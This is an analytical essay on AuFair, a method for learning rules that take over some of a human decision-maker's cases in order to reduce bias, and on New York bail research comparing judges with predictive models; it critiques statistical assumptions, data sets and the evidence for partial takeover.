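Choosing labels this way can also distort the estimate of bias. In the lender's example, the rule covers 30% of qualified women, and men's approval rate is 2 points higher than women's. Now suppose the algorithm collects extra labels for people the rule covers, so that the rule covers half of the qualified women in the sample. Because the rule approves everyone it covers, the women's approval rate appears to be 84% instead of 78%, and women seem to be 4 points ahead. The search would then try to close a lead that women don't have. Survey researchers correct for this by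 giving less weight to people who were more likely to be picked, but AuFair's formulas don't include such weights.

### When the search stops

The search ends when the label budget is used up. In Wang and Saar-Tsechansky's published algorithm, it acquires its first batch of labels in the third round and another batch every second round after that. With a budget of B labels and batches of b, it runs for 2B/b + 1 rounds. For example, a budget of 300 labels in batches of 10 gives 61 rounds.

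Under this schedule, the program sorts the rule sets before it gets new labels, so it has no labels for the first three sorts. Every rule set then has zero errors and the gap can't be calculated, so which rule sets survive is arbitrary. This wastes a little time in a search of 61 rounds, but with batches of 100 the same budget allows only seven rounds, and three of them would have no labels. The bank could avoid this by labelling a random batch before the search starts. The last batch arrives after the final sort, so it can affect the fronts only if the program sorts once more before finishing.

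Tying the length of the search to the label budget also makes it hard to tell how much extra labels help. If the batches stay the same size, ten times as many labels means about ten times as many rounds, so an improvement could come from the better information or from trying more rule sets. The link is unnecessary, because more rounds take only computer time and the search could continue with the labels it has until the frontier stops improving.

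AuFair's genetic algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best rule sets before the budget runs out, and a second run with different random draws may return different rules.

### Picking one rule set

A bank can use only one rule set at a time, so someone has to choose one from the frontier. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky first recalculate error and bias on validation data, cases the search did not use, and discard the rule sets that others now dominate. This is sensible because a search through thousands of combinations will find some that look good only on the cases used in the search. But validation also requires true labels. A real user would have to pay for extra labels or set some aside from the same budget.

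The bank can set a limit on the gap and choose the rule set with the fewest errors among those that meet it. With a limit of 5 points, that is B in the example. The bank can also compare how many mistakes each step along the frontier adds with how much it narrows the gap. Moving from A to B adds one mistake per 100 decisions and narrows the gap by 14 points. Moving from B to D adds two more mistakes and narrows the gap by only 2 points. Most people would stop at B, but the choice depends on how bad the mistakes are and whom they harm, which no algorithm can determine.

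The bank should look at more than error and bias, because two rule sets that match on both may differ in coverage or number of rules. One of them may also close the gap between groups by lowering the higher true positive rate instead of raising the lower one, so the bank should check each group's rate as well as the difference.

The bank should also be careful with small differences, because gaps estimated from a few labels are imprecise. If the validation data include only 50 deserving people from each group, a rule set with a measured bias of 0.04 could easily be no better than one with a measured bias of 0.10. And because the bank picks whichever rule set looks best, the figures for that rule set will tend to be too favourable. A final test on newly labelled cases would give a more accurate estimate.

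### Better ways to learn the rules

Since 2020, researchers have improved on hybrid rule sets in ways that could help AuFair, although they have mostly worked with black boxes rather than people. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) found that Wang's method, which searches randomly, produced very different coverage across runs with the same settings. A later method, companion rule lists, had a similar problem. On census data about income, in half of the runs, a user who wanted the rules to decide at least 25% of cases had to let them decide about 50%.

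HybridCORELS is guaranteed to find the best list of rules if it has time to finish. It builds the list one rule at a time, and the first rule that applies to a case decides it, so later rules can't correct the mistakes of earlier ones. If the opening rules already do worse than the best complete list found so far, the method can skip every list that starts with them. The user also sets a minimum coverage, which the final list is guaranteed to meet on the training data.

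AuFair could borrow this approach, but it couldn't abandon a list early just because the gap between groups is large. Mistakes only accumulate as a list grows, while each new rule can widen or narrow the gap. The search could still reject any finished list whose gap exceeds a limit. Repeating it with different limits would trace the whole frontier, including compromises like C that a weighted sum misses. The quality of the available true labels would still limit the results.

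In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) have already added a limit of this kind to HybridCORELS, but theirs applies to coverage. They trained thousands of hybrid models on three data sets and found that the rules often covered one group far more than another, in several cases by nearly 100 percentage points. The gap was usually largest when the rules and the black box each decided a substantial share of the cases. Models that were almost equally accurate also differed in which individuals their rules covered, so whether a person gets a readable decision can depend partly on chance.

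Limiting the difference in coverage to 5 points reduced accuracy only slightly and often made the decisions fairer. On data about defendants in Florida, among the models with the highest coverage, tightening the limit from 25 points to 5 reduced the average true positive rate gap between men and women from about 25 points to about 18. Such a limit would not suit every partial takeover. The lender's rule, for example, narrows the gap because it covers 30% of qualified women and no qualified men, so a limit of 5 points would rule it out.

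*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) replaces lists of rules with a sequence of small decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. Each tree decides the cases it can and passes the rest to the next, and a black box decides any that remain after the last tree. With the black box deciding about 40% of cases, the method came within 2 percentage points of a leading black box's accuracy on all 25 data sets. Hybrid rule sets and HybridCORELS could not match that without leaving most cases to the black box.

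Schwartz and colleagues found that a much simpler method can also do well. They grew an ordinary decision tree without considering the black box, then chose which branches should pass their cases to it. Across 15 data sets, this method's average score was within 0.6 points of those of methods that took the black box into account from the start, including one that searched almost exhaustively. They also proved that the simple method can't do much worse than the others if the black box is about equally accurate everywhere. When they built a data set in which the black box's accuracy varied sharply, the simple method did worse. A biased loan officer probably resembles that data set more than the other 15, because the officer judges qualified women less accurately than qualified men. The rules for such an officer should therefore take the officer's mistakes into account from the start, which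 requires true labels for cases the officer got wrong.

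## How well did the method do, and what did the tests leave out?

Wang and Saar-Tsechansky tested AuFair on public data for which all the true labels were available, so they could limit how many the method used and then check its decisions against the rest. Two of their three tasks were to predict whether each person in the Adult data, survey records of 48,842 Americans from 1994, earned at least $50,000 a year. They measured the gap between women and men in one of these tasks and the gap between races in the other. The third task was to predict who would reoffend, using records of felons on probation, with sex as the protected characteristic.

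The tests used no human decisions. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky instead used the yes-or-no predictions of a Lasso, a linear model that gives each recorded fact a weight and sets the least useful weights to zero. They trained it to predict the true labels as accurately as possible.

The tests used five-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the data into five parts and running everything five times, each time holding back a different part for testing. Of the remaining data, 80% went to training and 20% to validation. On the Adult dataset, each run had about 31,260 people for training, 7,810 for validation and 9,770 for testing.

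The tests compared AuFair with Hardt and colleagues' random flipping method and with two simpler corrections, which set everyone's group to the first or the second in the Lasso's input. These simpler corrections couldn't be applied to a loan officer who has met the applicant. They are also weak, because the Adult dataset records whether someone is a husband or a wife, which reveals their sex anyway.

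### What the rules achieved

The paper gives exact figures for only one rule set, the source of candidates A and B above. AuFair learned it from Adult with sex as the protected characteristic. On the test data, its three rules cut the Lasso's true positive rate gap from 0.18 to 0.04 and raised the error rate from 0.16 to 0.17. The rules were:

- Predict a high income for a wife with at least 10 years of education, unless her highest level is "some college".
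- Predict a high income for anyone with a PhD and at least 13 years of education.
- If neither of those applies, predict a low income for a divorced person whose highest level is high school.

In a test set of 9,770 people, a one-percentage-point increase in the error rate means about 100 more mistakes. The set includes about 356 women with high incomes. If the whole improvement in the gap came from them, about 50 more of them got the right answer, and total mistakes rose by about two for each of those 50. This estimate is rough because the published error rates are rounded.

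The rules are short enough to check, and they have some oddities. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) points out that Adult's figure for years of education is just the degree written as a number. The second condition in the PhD rule therefore does nothing. Only about 1% of the people in Adult have a doctorate and fewer than 5% are wives, so neither of the first two rules could cover the supposed minimum of 5% of the records. This run may have used a lower minimum. The first rule also helps only married women, so a single woman with a high income gets no benefit from it, even though the gap between women and men looks nearly closed.

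Wang and Saar-Tsechansky published their other results as curves. AuFair offered better compromises than random flipping on the three tasks. It made about as many mistakes as the corrections that changed the protected characteristic, but could reach much smaller gaps.

They then repeated the tests with 1%, 10% and 100% of the true labels. The results improved noticeably between 1% and 10% and very little after that. They considered AuFair's performance satisfactory even when it used 1% of the labels and the other methods used all of them. They also wrote that AuFair "entirely dominates" random flipping at every budget, although elsewhere they described some of its solutions as better only on error. Random flipping is not a demanding comparison, since it makes almost no use of the file.

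The levelling-off after 10% may only show that about 3,000 labels are enough for this task. The researchers took it as a sign that AuFair buys particularly informative labels, but random flipping levelled off in a similar way, and they did not compare their buying strategy with buying labels at random.

### Can 1% of the labels measure the gap?

The result at 1% matters most for a real organisation, and it is also the hardest to explain.

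On Adult, 1% of the training data is about 313 labels. Only people with high incomes count towards the true positive rate gap, and few of them are women. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) lists 16,192 women and 32,650 men in the data. About 11% of the women and 30% of the men have high incomes, according to *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*. Women with high incomes are therefore about 3.6% of the data, so a random sample of 313 people would include about 11 of them.

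The standard error, which is roughly the typical size of the error in an estimate, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

for a true positive rate p measured on n people. If p is 0.5 and n is 11, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors. The table gives the results for random samples, assuming a rate of 0.5 in both groups.

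| Share of labels | Labels | High-earning women | High-earning men | Standard error, women's rate | Standard error, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 313 | 11 | 63 | 15 points | 16 points |
| 10% | 3,126 | 114 | 627 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 100% | 31,259 | 1,140 | 6,269 | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |

With 1% of the labels, the estimate's typical error is almost as large as the 18-point gap to be corrected, and four times the 4-point gap that remained in the published example. With 10%, the estimate is accurate enough to tell those two gaps apart, which fits the improvement that Wang and Saar-Tsechansky saw.

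Comparing two rule sets is easier than measuring either one alone, because both are judged on the same people and much of the noise cancels out. But suppose a rule set closes the gap by 14 points because it corrects the Lasso's answer for 14% of high-earning women. A sample with 11 high-earning women has a 19% chance of including none of the women the rules help, and the rules would then show no benefit in the search.

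Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, measured this kind of error directly. They drew 200 labels at random from Adult, estimated the true positive rate gap between women and men, and repeated this 100 times for each of four models. The average error was 15 to 16.3 points, depending on the model, and the formula above predicts about 16. For race, the usual estimate was sometimes impossible because a sample had no high earners from one of the groups. In a separate simulation, the smaller group was 20% of the data and 20% of each group was positive. There they needed at least 96,000 labels, about twice the size of Adult, to be 95% sure of measuring a 5-point gap to within one point.

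Ji and colleagues reduced the error on the Adult dataset to between 4 and 12 points by also using the models' scores on unlabelled cases. If a loan officer were making the decisions, the bank would need a separate model to produce those scores.

Small samples can also make fair rules look unfair. Because the gap is an absolute difference, an error in either direction shows up as bias. With 313 random labels, a rule set with no gap would show an average gap of about 13 points. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) found that several common measures of disparity are too high in small samples for similar reasons. However, the search favors rule sets with small measured gaps, which pushes the measured gap down.

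AuFair may still have done well with 1% of the labels because of the validation data. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky do not say whether the validation labels counted towards the budget. If they used true labels for all 7,810 validation cases, they chose the final rule sets with 25 times as many labels as the search had, and with a standard error of only about 3 points. The search would then only have to produce some good candidates by chance. A bank with only 313 labels in total wouldn't have this advantage.

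Selective buying may have helped too. If it raised the number of high-earning women in the sample from 11 to 45, the standard error of their true positive rate would fall by half. But AuFair favours cases covered by rules whose accuracy is uncertain, not high-earning women in particular, and those cases could just as easily contribute nothing to the gap.

Selective buying also distorts the estimate of the gap. AuFair could correct for this by weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection, as *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) did, because AuFair sets those chances itself. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that the distortion can help when training neural networks on little data. That finding helps AuFair little, because it needs an accurate measure of the gap as well as a good model.

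### A linear model is not a loan officer

The other main weakness of the tests is that no human took part, which more labels would not fix. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describe three influences on a judge's prediction: recorded facts, such as age and criminal history; private information, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo; and noise, such as tiredness or an irrelevant impression of the defendant's manner. The Lasso has only the recorded facts.

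Leaving out private information probably makes the rules look better than they are. A rule that takes a case from a judge loses whatever the judge would have noticed in court, but one that takes a case from the Lasso loses nothing, because both use the same file. Leaving out noise has the opposite effect. A rule always gives the same answer to the same file, and this consistency helps more when the rule replaces an erratic person than when it replaces a model that is already consistent. The Lasso also decides each case separately, but *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that a person's decision on one case can depend on the other cases they handle.

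The Lasso was trained to be accurate, so its bias against women comes from the pattern of incomes in the data and the limits of a linear model, rather than from prejudice. Such a model can adjust its prediction for being a wife and for having a degree, but it can't make a further adjustment for wives who have degrees. A rule with several conditions can pick out that group, so the tests gave the rules a kind of mistake they are well suited to correct. A biased loan officer may make quite different mistakes.

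In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether real decision-makers resemble simple models, using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they built every small decision tree that predicted the decisions about as well as the best one. The share of decisions that none of these trees predicted correctly ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates. The researchers read the records for a sample of these decisions. Every decision in the sample involved errors in the data, charges from outside the county that were missing from the data, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but nobody had entered.

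Once they had set those cases aside, a small decision tree could predict between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's decisions. Magistrates refused release on a personal bond (release without paying bail) in 82.5% of all the cases, so a model that always predicted refusal would also do well. Still, the result suggests that a simple model can imitate much of what a judge does. It can't imitate the decisions that depend on private information, which are the ones it is most likely to get wrong if it takes over.

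The magistrates also differed from each other. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same decision 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. A court might need a separate rule set for each judge, and would then have to divide its label budget among them. AuFair's tests used a single, perfectly consistent decision-maker.

A more realistic simulation would start from real people's decisions. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) did this for loans, using a model of evaluators' decisions that separates biased preferences from biased beliefs. When the researchers removed the bias from the simulated evaluators, the gap in true positive rates for new applicants was smaller than an algorithm's (2.0 points against 4.0), but for repeat applicants it was larger (2.7 against 1.9). Using real people's predictions would be better still, and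 *FiFAR* (2023), which provides artificial fraud experts for research on deferral, recommends doing so wherever they are available.

### Would a fair model alone have done better?

Wang and Saar-Tsechansky did not compare AuFair with a single fair model that decides every case, or with learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues had proposed three years earlier. The first omission is especially serious because, with 100% of the labels, anyone could train an accurate and fair model to replace the original decision-maker. If that model did as well as AuFair, there would be no reason to keep the person on grounds of accuracy or fairness.

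This comparison would have been easy to run on Adult but would have revealed little about people, because the decision-maker there is a Lasso, and another model could learn from the same data whatever is lost by replacing it. The case for keeping a loan officer is that the officer knows things the data leave out, so a useful comparison needs real decisions by people with that knowledge.

### The trouble with Adult

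Two of the three tasks used the Adult data set, so the evidence for AuFair depends heavily on it. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) found more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used Adult, and *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 studies that did, more than for any other data set in its review.

The popular Adult dataset is not a good model of a decision. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains that the dataset's creators assembled it to compare learning algorithms. The people in it aren't applying for anything. Earning more than $50,000 doesn't make someone deserve a favourable decision, and a woman loses nothing if a model predicts that she earns less.

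Another problem is that the $50,000 cut-off makes high accuracy easy to reach for women and Black people. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and Ding and colleagues calculated that $50,000 was the 89th percentile for women and the 88th for Black people. A model can therefore be right about most people in these groups by always predicting an income below the cut-off. A standard model was 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% for Black people, compared with 85% overall, whereas in most applications models tend to do worse on disadvantaged groups.

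Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with the original incomes so that they could try cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000. Making decisions fair reduced accuracy considerably more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. In AuFair's best-known result, the gap fell by 14 points with only one extra mistake per 100 decisions, but the same reduction might cause many more mistakes with a different cut-off.

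The probation data have the selective labels problem. They show which felons reoffended after a court put them on probation, but not whether those sent to prison would have reoffended if they had been given probation instead. Rules learned from these data might not work for everyone a judge has to sentence.

Better data now exist. Ding and colleagues created new prediction tasks from American surveys, including one on the incomes of 1.66 million people, and found that the effect of fairness methods varied greatly between states. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points to FairGround, a larger collection of data sets for this kind of research, but notes that most studies have tested fairness methods on one data set at a time.

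### Has anyone tried it since?

Since 2020, nobody appears to have published a replication or direct extension of AuFair, or a test of it with people. The closest work is by Jabbar Zare and colleagues, who used Adult among other datasets. They retrained each version of their hybrid models on 1,000 random resamples of the data to see how much the results changed, a far tougher check of stability than AuFair's five runs. But their rules split the cases with a black-box model, not a person. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky later helped develop the advice system TeamRules.

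## Which decisions of real judges would a model improve?

Economists have used bail hearings in New York City to test the idea behind AuFair on real decision-makers. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, looked for decisions that a model could have improved and estimated what would have happened if the model had made them. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, report more of the figures. This research used decisions that judges had already made, so it did not affect whether any defendant was jailed.

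New York suits such a test because its judges were supposed to consider only one question, which was whether the defendant would come back to court. The true label is therefore 1 for a defendant who would attend every court date if released. (The published paper's summary refers to misconduct, but in Rambachan's 2022 draft and the report with Ludwig the main outcome is a missed court date.)

### What would the detained defendants have done?

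Nobody knows how many detained defendants would have come to court (the selective labels problem), which makes bias very hard to measure. Between November 2008 and November 2013, New York's 25 busiest judges released 77.7% of white defendants and 69.9% of Black defendants. Of those they released, 13.1% of white defendants and 16.1% of Black defendants missed court.

A group's true positive rate is the share of its defendants who were released and came to court, divided by the share who would have come to court if released. The first share is 67.5% for white defendants and 58.6% for Black defendants. The second depends on how many of the detained defendants would have come to court, and the table shows how the gap between the two groups' true positive rates changes with different guesses.

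| Guess about the detained defendants | White rate | Black rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every white one would have missed court, and no Black one | 100% | 66.1% | 33.9 points |
| They would have missed court as often as released defendants of their race | 77.7% | 69.9% | 7.8 points |
| Twice as often | 80.4% | 74.2% | 6.2 points |
| Three times as often | 83.3% | 79.0% | 4.3 points |
| Every Black one would have missed court, and no white one | 75.2% | 100% | 24.8 points, in favour of Black defendants |

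The first and last guesses are absurd, but the moderate ones still differ by nearly a factor of two. AuFair assumes that an organisation can buy missing labels. These labels can't be bought, because no panel of experts can find out whether someone who spent the month in jail would have come to court.

Using released defendants with similar files to estimate what detained defendants would have done is risky, because the judge may have seen something that isn't in the file. Suppose two men have the same age, charge and record, and the judge releases one but detains the other because he seemed likely to leave town. The detained man is then a worse risk than the released one, and a model that has learned only from released defendants will underestimate his risk.

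### Using lenient judges to check strict ones

Rambachan dealt with both problems by comparing judges. New York's bail judges work shifts on a rotating calendar, and lawyers have little influence over which judge hears a case. So judges who work similar shifts in the same courtroom in the same month see similar defendants on average, even in ways nobody records. But some of these judges release many more people than others.

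Suppose a lenient judge sees 100 defendants with low-risk files. The judge releases 95, and 5 of them miss court. We don't know how many of the 5 who stay in jail would also have missed court, so if the judge had released everyone, between 5 and 10 of the 100 would have missed court.

The same range should hold for the strict judge's 100 defendants, because they are similar. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 3 miss court, and detains 40. So between 2 and 7 of those 40 (at most 17.5%) would have missed court if released. At least 33 were jailed even though they would have come to court.

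In general, let u be the largest share of defendants who could miss court if everyone went free. This is the lenient judge's share who went free and missed court, plus the share that judge detained. If a is the strict judge's share who went free and missed court, and d is the share the strict judge detained, the missed-court rate among the strict judge's detained defendants is at most

(u − a) / d.

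Here that is (0.10 − 0.03) / 0.40. The range is useful only if some judges release nearly everyone.

Arnold and colleagues, who estimated racial discrimination among New York's judges, went further and extended the trend across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everybody. This gives a single estimate, whereas Rambachan gets a range. Rambachan objects that the estimate may depend on the assumed shape of the trend if no real judge comes close to releasing everybody.

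Both approaches need judges to be assigned to cases close to randomly. Rambachan and Ludwig ran 11 checks on whether lenient judges saw different kinds of defendants, and found a statistically significant difference only for young Black defendants (p = 0.04). The difference was tiny, and one such result in 11 could easily be chance.

### How the test finds mistakes

A judge who detains many people may consider a missed court date more serious than other judges do. Rambachan didn't count this preference as a mistake. The test flags a judge only if no consistent preference could explain the decisions, even if the judge made accurate predictions and had any possible private information.

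A judge who predicts accurately could release everyone whose risk of missing court is below 30% and detain everyone else. The judge can use any information to make the predictions, including how the defendant behaves in the courtroom. The released defendants in any group should then miss court less than 30% of the time on average, and the detained defendants in any group should have an average risk of at least 30%. So no group of released defendants should miss court more often than any group of detained defendants would have.

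The strict judge in the example breaks this rule if the judge also releases 50 defendants with high-risk files and 20 of them miss court. No single cut-off fits both decisions, because releasing a group with a 40% miss rate implies a cut-off of at least 40%, while detaining low-risk defendants, at most 17.5% of whom would have missed court, implies one of at most 17.5%. Jailing 100 of these high-risk defendants instead of 100 of the low-risk ones would keep the jail population the same and prevent at least 22 missed court appearances. The judge can't justify these decisions by private information, because the judge had already used it to choose whom to release.

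Rambachan calls this a misranking. With the real data, the search for misrankings went as follows:

1. Choose which recorded characteristics may affect a judge's preferences, and compare only defendants who share them.
2. Train a model to predict missed court dates from the file, using defendants released by judges other than the 25.
3. Sort the 25 judges' defendants into ten levels of predicted risk, called deciles.
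4. For each judge and decile, calculate how often the released defendants missed court. Then use the most lenient fifth of judges to calculate the highest possible rate for the detained ones.
5. Check whether released defendants in the riskier half missed court more often than detained defendants in the safer half could have, by more than chance would explain.

The deciles are necessary in practice because the files contained 134,062 different combinations of characteristics, with about four cases each, even when every characteristic was reduced to a yes or no.

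The first step is the easiest to dispute. If every characteristic of a defendant could affect a judge's preferences, the judge could have a separate cut-off for each kind of defendant, and no decision would count as a mistake. So Rambachan had to assume that some characteristics, such as past missed court dates, matter to a judge only as evidence of what the defendant will do next. Rambachan ran four versions of the test, in which preferences could depend on nothing in the file, on race, on race and age, or on race and whether the charge was a felony.

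Judges do not always satisfy such an assumption. Manchanda and colleagues found that magistrates in Harris County sometimes released people with pending felony charges, reasoning that the pending case would ensure punishment if they reoffended. For those magistrates, a pending charge affected how much was at stake as well as how risky the defendant was. A New York judge who thought the same way could fail the test without mispredicting anything. Rambachan and Ludwig raise a similar worry about family circumstances, which are not in the data. A single parent might be more likely to miss court, and the judge might also be especially reluctant to jail them.

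Because the test allows race to affect a judge's preferences, it detects bad predictions but not prejudice. A judge who deliberately held Black defendants to a stricter cut-off than white defendants would pass, as long as the judge ranked defendants correctly within each group.

### What did the 25 judges get wrong?

The 25 judges heard 243,118 cases between them, and each heard at least 5,000. The table shows how many judges failed each version of the test. Testing 25 judges gives 25 chances of a false alarm, and the last column corrects for this.

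| What may affect a judge's preferences | Judges who failed | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the file | 12 | 6 |
| Race | 12 | 6 |
| Race and age | 12 | 5 |
| Race and felony charge | 14 | 8 |

The headline result that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes comes from the 5 out of 25 in the third row. The figure is a minimum because the test may be too weak to detect some judges' mistakes. But the test covered only the busiest 25 of the 265 judges in the data, which gives little support for applying the figure to all judges in New York City, as the paper's summary does.

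Each judge's largest misranking involved the two lowest or two highest risk deciles, and most of these misrankings concerned Black defendants. They did for 9 of the 12 judges who failed the version with race and age, and for 13 of the 14 who failed the version with race and felony charge. Black defendants made up only 52% of the cases, so their share of the cases does not explain the pattern. However, these counts leave out each judge's smaller misrankings, and they use the uncorrected lists, so a few of the judges may be false alarms.

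No judge failed in the middle six deciles. Where the data allowed an estimate, the judges who failed had underreacted to the file. They treated the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were, so they detained too many of the safest and released too many of the riskiest. Rambachan and Ludwig estimate that mistakes affected about 31% of decisions for the median judge who failed the version with race and age.

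Counting new arrests as well as missed court dates raised the minimum number of judges who failed to 16 of the 25. But New York's judges were not supposed to consider the risk of a new arrest, so a judge who properly ignored it could appear bad at predicting it. When Rambachan and Ludwig let judges weigh missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime separately, the minimum returned to 5.

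### Taking over everything or only the extremes

Rambachan then compared three arrangements for the judges who had failed. In the first, the judges decided every case, as they had in reality. In the second, a model decided every case. In the third, the model decided cases in the two lowest and two highest risk deciles, and the judge decided the rest.

The comparison needs a way to weigh the two kinds of mistake. Let k be the harm of detaining someone who would have come to court, relative to the harm of releasing someone who misses it. The average loss per case is then

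(share released who miss court + k × share detained who would have come) / (1 + k),

and welfare is higher when this loss is lower. A defendant with risk p causes an expected harm of p if released and k × (1 − p) if detained, so release is better when p is below k / (1 + k). If an unnecessary detention is half as bad as a missed court date, for example, the cut-off is one third.

Nobody knows exactly what the detained defendants would have done if released, so the welfare under each arrangement can only be estimated as a range. Rambachan compared the arrangements by the lowest welfare in each range.

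| Who decides | Worst-case welfare compared with the judges alone |
|---|---|
| The model in the four extreme deciles, the judge elsewhere | Never lower, and up to 20% higher |
| The model everywhere | Higher for most values of k, but up to 25% lower for some |

Full replacement either didn't help or did harm when k was between 0.3 and 0.8. Fully replacing judges who had passed the test could also do harm.

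The likely explanation is that the file is highly informative about defendants at the extremes, where these judges made too little use of it, but is a poor guide to who will come back among those in the middle. For that middle group, what the judge notices in person can change the decision, and a model that takes the case doesn't have that information. The model's predictions from the file were imperfect enough to allow for this. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who didn't, it gave the higher risk to the one who missed court only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

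The release rates support this explanation. When k was between 0.3 and 0.8, the model released about as many people as the judges did. Because their trade-offs were similar, the comparison depended mostly on which had better information, and the judges often did better. For other values of k, some of the model's advantage came from releasing more or fewer people, as the chosen k required. A court might get part of that benefit by telling its judges to be more lenient or more strict.

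The percentages compare the judges' worst case with the model's, so a figure of 25% does not predict how much harm full replacement would do. The two worst cases cannot both be true, because the judges do worst if most of the people they detained would have come to court, while a model that releases those same people does worst if they would have missed it. The benefit of partial takeover may also be slightly overstated, because Rambachan chose the four deciles after seeing that these judges made their largest mistakes there, and then measured the benefit on the same judges' cases.

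Still, this is the best evidence that partial takeover can improve the decisions of real people. It also suggests looking for suitable cases where the file is most informative and the person underuses it.

### The case for replacing judges outright

Earlier work on the same New York data gave more support to replacing judges entirely. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared the city's judges with a single model. According to Manchanda and colleagues, the results showed that models could predict missed court dates better than judges while reducing both detention and racial disparities.

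Rambachan criticizes this comparison for pooling the judges. It supports conclusions about their predictions only if all of them have the same preferences, apply those preferences equally to every kind of defendant, and have equally good private information. If some judges are strict because of their preferences, the model can look like a better predictor when it is only more lenient. The two results are compatible, though, because full replacement could be better on a best estimate and still carry a risk of being worse.

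Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, showed that a model does not have to be complicated to compete with judges. They used 165,000 cases of non-violent crime from a large American city between 2010 and 2015. Their checklist gives defendants points for being young and for having missed court before, and it releases everyone with fewer than 10.5 points. Written out as rules, it releases anyone who:

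- has never missed court,
- is at least 26 and has missed court once,
- is at least 31 and has missed court no more than twice, or
- is at least 51.

The checklist releases some defendants without bail and requires the rest to pay it. Judges had released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants missed court. Jung and colleagues estimated that the checklist would release 84% without bail, so about half as many people would face bail, and that 13.6% of all defendants would miss court. The checklist did almost as well as a random forest, a complex model that used 64 characteristics.

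The judges in that city also seem to have given too little weight to the file. They released about half of the young defendants who had missed court four or more times and about half of the older defendants who had missed it once. They also disagreed widely, with some releasing more than 90% of defendants and others only 50%.

These estimates rest on a stronger assumption than Rambachan's. When the checklist would release someone the judge had not released, Jung and colleagues predicted the outcome from the file, assuming that judges had no other information that mattered. They then tested how much the estimated missed-court rate would change if this assumption were wrong. If a hidden trait doubled a defendant's odds of release and also doubled or halved the odds of missing court, the rate typically moved by half a percentage point. With a factor of three, it moved by about one point. A one-point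 error would be three times the increase they estimated, but it would hardly weaken the case for releasing so many more people.

The list is encouraging for partial takeover because a court could adopt only part of it. For instance, it could release everyone who has never missed court and leave the remaining cases to judges.

### Would fixing these mistakes narrow the racial gap?

Rambachan's welfare measure counts missed court dates and unnecessary detentions regardless of who the defendant is. As the paper acknowledges, it does not measure fairness, so a 20% improvement could come with a larger or smaller gap in true positive rates.

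It may seem that the gap must shrink if the largest mistakes concern Black defendants. But the mistakes go in both directions. Take 100 Black defendants who would come to court if released, and suppose 30 of them are in the lowest risk deciles, where the judge releases 27. Another 12 are in the highest deciles, where the judge releases 6. A model that releases all of the 30 and none of the 12 changes the group's true positive rate by

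0.30 × (1 − 0.90) + 0.12 × (0 − 0.50) = −0.03.

The rate falls by 3 points, even if the model makes fewer mistakes overall, because some people with high-risk files would have come to court. Whether the gap widens then depends on how the rate changes for white defendants.

If a model takes over decisions only to release people, it can't lower either group's release rate, but it can still widen the gap between them. In the cases of the 25 busiest judges, 57% of Black defendants and 42% of white defendants had missed court before. A rule that releases everyone who has never missed court would cover about 43% of Black defendants and 58% of white defendants. Assuming those shares also hold among defendants who would come to court, the rule narrows the gap only if the judges had been detaining the Black defendants it covers at least 35% more often than the white ones.

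Rambachan's appendix breaks down the effects of full replacement by race. In the range of k where the model did no better than the judges, the losses were particularly large for white defendants. These losses combine the harm of missed court dates and detentions, so we can't tell from them which group's deserving members gained or lost more.

Other research has aimed directly at fairness. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Study finds algorithms used appropriately can reduce racial disparities* describes a simulation that automatically releases everyone charged with a misdemeanour or non-violent felony. For more serious charges, judges use a risk score and jail only people at moderate or high risk. Detention falls by 51%, to 13% of both Black and white defendants and 14% of Latino defendants. These nearly equal rates come close to demographic parity, but we can learn little from them about whether defendants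 who should be released have equal chances of release. The simulation also assumes that judges follow the score, but real judges often override such recommendations.

A court would have to estimate the true positive rate gap despite the selective labels in order to choose a takeover that narrows it. For each group, the court lacks only the share of defendants who would come to court if everyone were released. Lenient judges' decisions can give a range for that share, as in the example of the two judges, and therefore a range for the gap. The court could then prefer the rules whose largest possible gap is smallest. Arnold and colleagues' approach would give a single estimate instead of a range, and they have also used it to measure discrimination by risk scores.

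### What the bail reform changed

The New York decisions were all made before the state rewrote its bail law. Since January 2020, judges have not been allowed to set bail or order detention for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice (2023), a research group in New York. When they do set bail, they must consider what the defendant can afford. Later amendments made more cases eligible for bail but kept the law's basic structure.

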